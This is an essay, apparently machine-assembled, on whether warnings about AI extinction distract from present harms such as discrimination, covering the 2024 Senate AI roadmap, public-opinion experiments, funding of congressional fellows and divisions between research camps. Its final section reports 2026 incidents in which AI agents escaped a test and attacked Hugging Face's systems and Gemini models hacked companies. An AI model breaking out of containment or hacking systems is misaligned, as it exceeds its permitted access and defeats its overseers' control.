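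Venkatasubramanian first compared the roadmap, in a post on X, to recycled work that a student hands in to get a passing grade. "I wonder if they used ChatGPT to generate it," he added. After reading it more carefully, he told Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, that he felt "disappointment and sadness". He objected to its "deep giveaways for defense projects" and its "superficial lip service" to civil rights, bias and accountability, and complained that the senators had ignored the Blueprint and later work by federal agencies. Lazzaro (2024), in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*, reported that he felt "betrayed" after he and other AI ethicists had taken part in good faith.

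His complaint about discrimination is fair, given how little the senators wrote about it. He did not mention that they had backed the CREATE AI Act and a privacy law, and he did not blame existential-risk advocates for the roadmap. He criticised the spending on defence and observed that the roadmap's most enthusiastic supporters were groups opposed to any regulation of AI. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, did object to the roadmap's focus on extreme dangers, which he called "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". He wanted Congress to focus on preserving innovation and on problems for which there was evidence.

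Schumer denied that the senators were putting off a decision. The Hill reported that he expected committees to produce bipartisan bills that could pass before the end of the year. Congress did not pass the CREATE AI Act or any comprehensive AI law in 2024.

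## Do the two concerns compete, and where does the divide stand now?

Venkatasubramanian did not blame existential-risk advocates when the Senate roadmap gave discrimination so little space. Other critics do blame them for this kind of neglect. Their reasoning goes by the name of the distraction argument and runs roughly as follows:

1. Public concern, lawmakers' time, and the money and staff for dealing with AI are all limited.
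2. Warnings about extinction take up some of each.
3. Without those warnings, much of this would have gone to harms AI already causes.
4. The warnings therefore leave people less protected from those harms.

Critics also consider the diversion unfair because existing systems harm marginalised groups most, and those groups must wait while others deal with dangers that may never arrive. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe this complaint as one of "deferred justice".

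The third premise is the hardest to test because it concerns what would have happened if nobody had warned about extinction. It is also more plausible for some resources, such as senators' time for hearings, than for others, such as public concern, since people can worry about two things at once.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Torben Swoboda and six colleagues divided the distraction argument into four claims: that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. They found these claims "largely unsupported", though they accepted that some distraction was possible. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they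 thought ChatGPT's success explained this better than fear of extinction did.

One of the seven, Risto Uuk, worked for the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to check their evidence carefully. They note that Google searches about AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction was rising, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. But ChatGPT probably increased interest in every AI problem, so present harms could have received more attention than before and still less than they would have without the warnings about extinction.

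### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that can supply the missing comparison. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

Participants in three groups each saw five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were in the next ten years,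 and how significant their impact would be.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. "Not significant" means the result could easily be chance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| Rating | First measurement | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12, not significant |
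| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

People who read about extinction took it more seriously, but they did not consistently take immediate harms less seriously. The only result that favours the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June. Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms could kill everyone. They may have understood "impact" as something closer to the effect on their own lives.

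Reading five headlines is little exposure compared with years of news coverage. The rating scales also let people score both kinds of harm highly, whereas a legislator choosing the next bill has to prioritize. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems. A research review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), likewise treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

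### Lawmakers' time

Schumer held his forum on existential risk, titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", on December 6, 2023. Civil rights had no forum of its own, which seems to support the argument that existential risk distracts from present harms. But even at the existential-risk forum, attendees heard the case for putting present harms first.

Janet Haven, who directed the research institute Data & Society, made that case in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023). She listed racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions about benefits and civil rights abuses in policing. She accepted that a doomsday scenario was possible but saw no evidence that justified making it Congress's main concern. She pointed out that governments that tried to prevent nuclear war had already seen what nuclear weapons do.

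Haven wanted Congress to turn principles like the Blueprint's into law. She argued that this would also prepare the country for new dangers, because mandatory testing would reveal them and a right to stop using unsafe systems would help contain them. As an example, she cited research in which scientists tested whether generative AI could create new poisons and bioweapons. The example supports testing, but it also shows that people test for a catastrophe only when someone is already worried about it.

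Malo Bourgon put the opposite view to the same forum. He heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) called human extinction the most likely result of building such AI before researchers know how to align its goals with people's. He acknowledged that the systems of 2023 posed no existential threat. He also described a present harm, saying that image generators were threatening his wife's graphic design business.

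Bourgon asked for a federal office with the power to license the most advanced AI, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition that would forbid smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. He and Haven both wanted more testing, which a single law could have required. But senators drafting a chip registry would have had less time for the harms on Haven's list.

Congress passed neither kind of law in 2024, so one did not take the other's place. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* recounts that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised models could prove just as disruptive. Some legislators have adopted the distraction argument. The UK House of Lords called fears about human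 existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

Competition is more likely inside an agency with a limited staff. In March 2024 Data & Society and other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo about the new US AI Safety Institute. They wanted it to cover the whole range of harms from algorithms, and feared that speculative risks would overshadow well-known ones. Bourgon wanted companies to send the same institute the results of their tests for dangerous capabilities, and suggested giving it the power to stop development that threatened national security. Its staff could not have given both jobs their full attention. But the civil society groups wrote only months after the government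 announced the institute, so their letter is evidence of their fears, not that the institute had dropped any work.

### Money and staff

The most specific evidence for the distraction argument is about who advises senators. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who led the AI inquiry with Schumer, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced plans for AI licensing, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

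A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for congressional fellows. Critics feared that the network of fellows would lead Congress to concentrate on long-term risks and neglect rules that would "tie the hands of tech firms" sooner. Open Philanthropy said the fellows research technology policy and educate members and colleagues. It was also the first funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find these posts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy presented Horizon as an answer to policymakers' real trouble keeping up with new technology.

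Politico's report established that the fellows had access, but their achievements are less clear. If the aim was to require licences for advanced AI, it failed in the 2024 roadmap that Heinrich, Rounds and Young wrote with Schumer. The fellows may still have influenced which subjects the senators considered important.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying the federal government in 2022, according to Lazzaro. The salaries of a dozen or so fellows would cost a small fraction of that. Opposition from companies that do not want new rules is at least as plausible an explanation for the missing civil rights law as the influence of fellows who wanted different rules.

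Research funding is another possible source of competition. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the European nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) cite a figure of $336 million for what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research. They also looked at job advertisements from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2025 and found fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society than on speculative scenarios. The advertisements show hiring at only one point in time, and the $336 million was a loss to AI ethics only if the donor would otherwise have spent it there. A donor worried about extinction might instead have funded work on another catastrophic risk.

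Academic publishing shows little sign that safety research is crowding out ethics research. Roytburg and Miller searched 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025 and sorted the relevant papers by vocabulary. They found 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics. Their safety category includes plenty of work unrelated to extinction, such as protecting models from hackers. They also left out preprints, where much safety research first appears. Even so, AI ethics researchers were still publishing in large numbers.

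### Do the two camps work together?

The two concerns rarely compete, but Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations on papers stayed within one camp. Most of the connections between the camps ran through 5% of the papers, so losing a few researchers could cut many of them. The separation is weaker in what people write about. Among researchers with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields.

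In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to score 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers on how seriously they discussed the other field and how far they combined the two. Most of the papers (95.4%) did not engage substantially with the other field, while 32 attacked its approach and 59 tried to bring the two together. AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack, though only 1.5% of them did. When the researchers checked a sample themselves, they agreed with the model only moderately at first, and more after considering its reasons. The small counts are therefore approximate, but the general pattern is clear.

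The two camps are rarely as hostile in their research as they are in public, and most researchers ignore the other camp. Often this is harmless, because a paper on how robots explore their surroundings has no need to discuss hiring. It is more wasteful when both camps study the same problem. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found shared interests in explaining how models reach their answers, in checking whether benchmarks measure what they should, and in weak governance. The two fields overlap most directly on human values, where safety researchers have methods for training a model to follow people's preferences and ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should follow.

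### New allies and old opponents

In AlgorithmWatch's 2025 paper, Loi and colleagues wrote that they take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, and approved of companies testing whether their models could help with chemical and biological weapons. But they rejected AGI as the sole focus of policy. They argued partly that present harms can themselves lead to catastrophe, for example if human rights violations weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against an existential threat. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) made a similar argument but did not estimate how likely such a chain of events was.

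Loi and colleagues mainly oppose longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. Longtermists may multiply even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, and no present injustice can outweigh the result. Loi and colleagues argue that the two sides will remain "structurally at odds" as long as longtermists calculate this way. This is a good objection to that calculation, but many warnings about extinction do not depend on the calculation. Huw Price's argument in *Big Bang, Low Bar* works even if one counts only people alive today, and Bourgon thought extinction was likely.

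In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter, more than 50,000 people soon signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and public figures from the left and the right. The policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the statement gave no details of how a ban would work.

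That alliance is broader than the one behind the extinction statement, but mostly in politics and religion, and it does not show that AI ethics researchers have changed their minds. The demand for public support does bring the institute closer to critics who have long said that technical experts should not decide alone.

In late April 2026 the left-wing US senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" with Tegmark among the speakers. Tegmark welcomed what he called the "Bernie to Bannon coalition", referring to the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The linguist Emily Bender, who had co-written the AI ethics paper that the pause letter cited, and the sociologist Alex Hanna were appalled. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played clips of the panel and criticized it in detail with their guest, the policy researcher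 Nathalie Maréchal.

Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour but spent most of the event on extinction. Maréchal objected to the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, because nuclear weapons exist and nobody imagines that they make decisions. She thought such talk hid the responsibility of the people who build AI and profit from it. Venkatasubramanian had made a similar point when he said of AI, "It's us." Maréchal also warned that effective altruists, whose movement uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, were spending heavily on congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks.

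Maréchal's own account suggests that Sanders did not have to choose between the two concerns. A few weeks earlier, she had attended an event he held with union leaders about AI and workers, and had been impressed apart from a few remarks about extinction. He was evidently still campaigning on labour while he warned about extinction.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, during a supposedly secure test. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) reports that the agents worked together to break out and attack the computer systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Google disclosed that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) reported for NPR that some researchers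 thought companies were racing ahead while safety measures lagged.

Loss of control is therefore no longer purely speculative, and existential-risk advocates now have the past case they lacked in 2023. But a break-in at one company is very far from extinction, and the link between the two rests on argument alone. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blamed OpenAI for failing to restrict the agents properly and criticised journalists for repeating the industry's account of the agents' power. That correction is useful, but a company that fails to restrict its own agents has still lost control of them. The escape also happened during a test, so rules that apply only after deployment would not have prevented it.

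The case for dealing with present harms is as strong as it was before July. A biased program still harms the applicants it rejects, even though another AI system has hacked a company. In September, Bode (2026) restated the distraction argument in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, writing that the press's obsession with doomsday misdirects attention from the fact that regulators no longer function. On the same day, Futrelle (2026) took the opposite view of fear in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, but also called for aggressive regulation.

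Other opponents of existential-risk advocates want AI left unregulated. Johnston (2026) found in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting online attacks on people who warn about AI, although he acknowledged that well-funded groups were spreading the warnings too. Anyone who wants AI left unregulated must also oppose the anti-discrimination rules that Venkatasubramanian asked Congress to pass.
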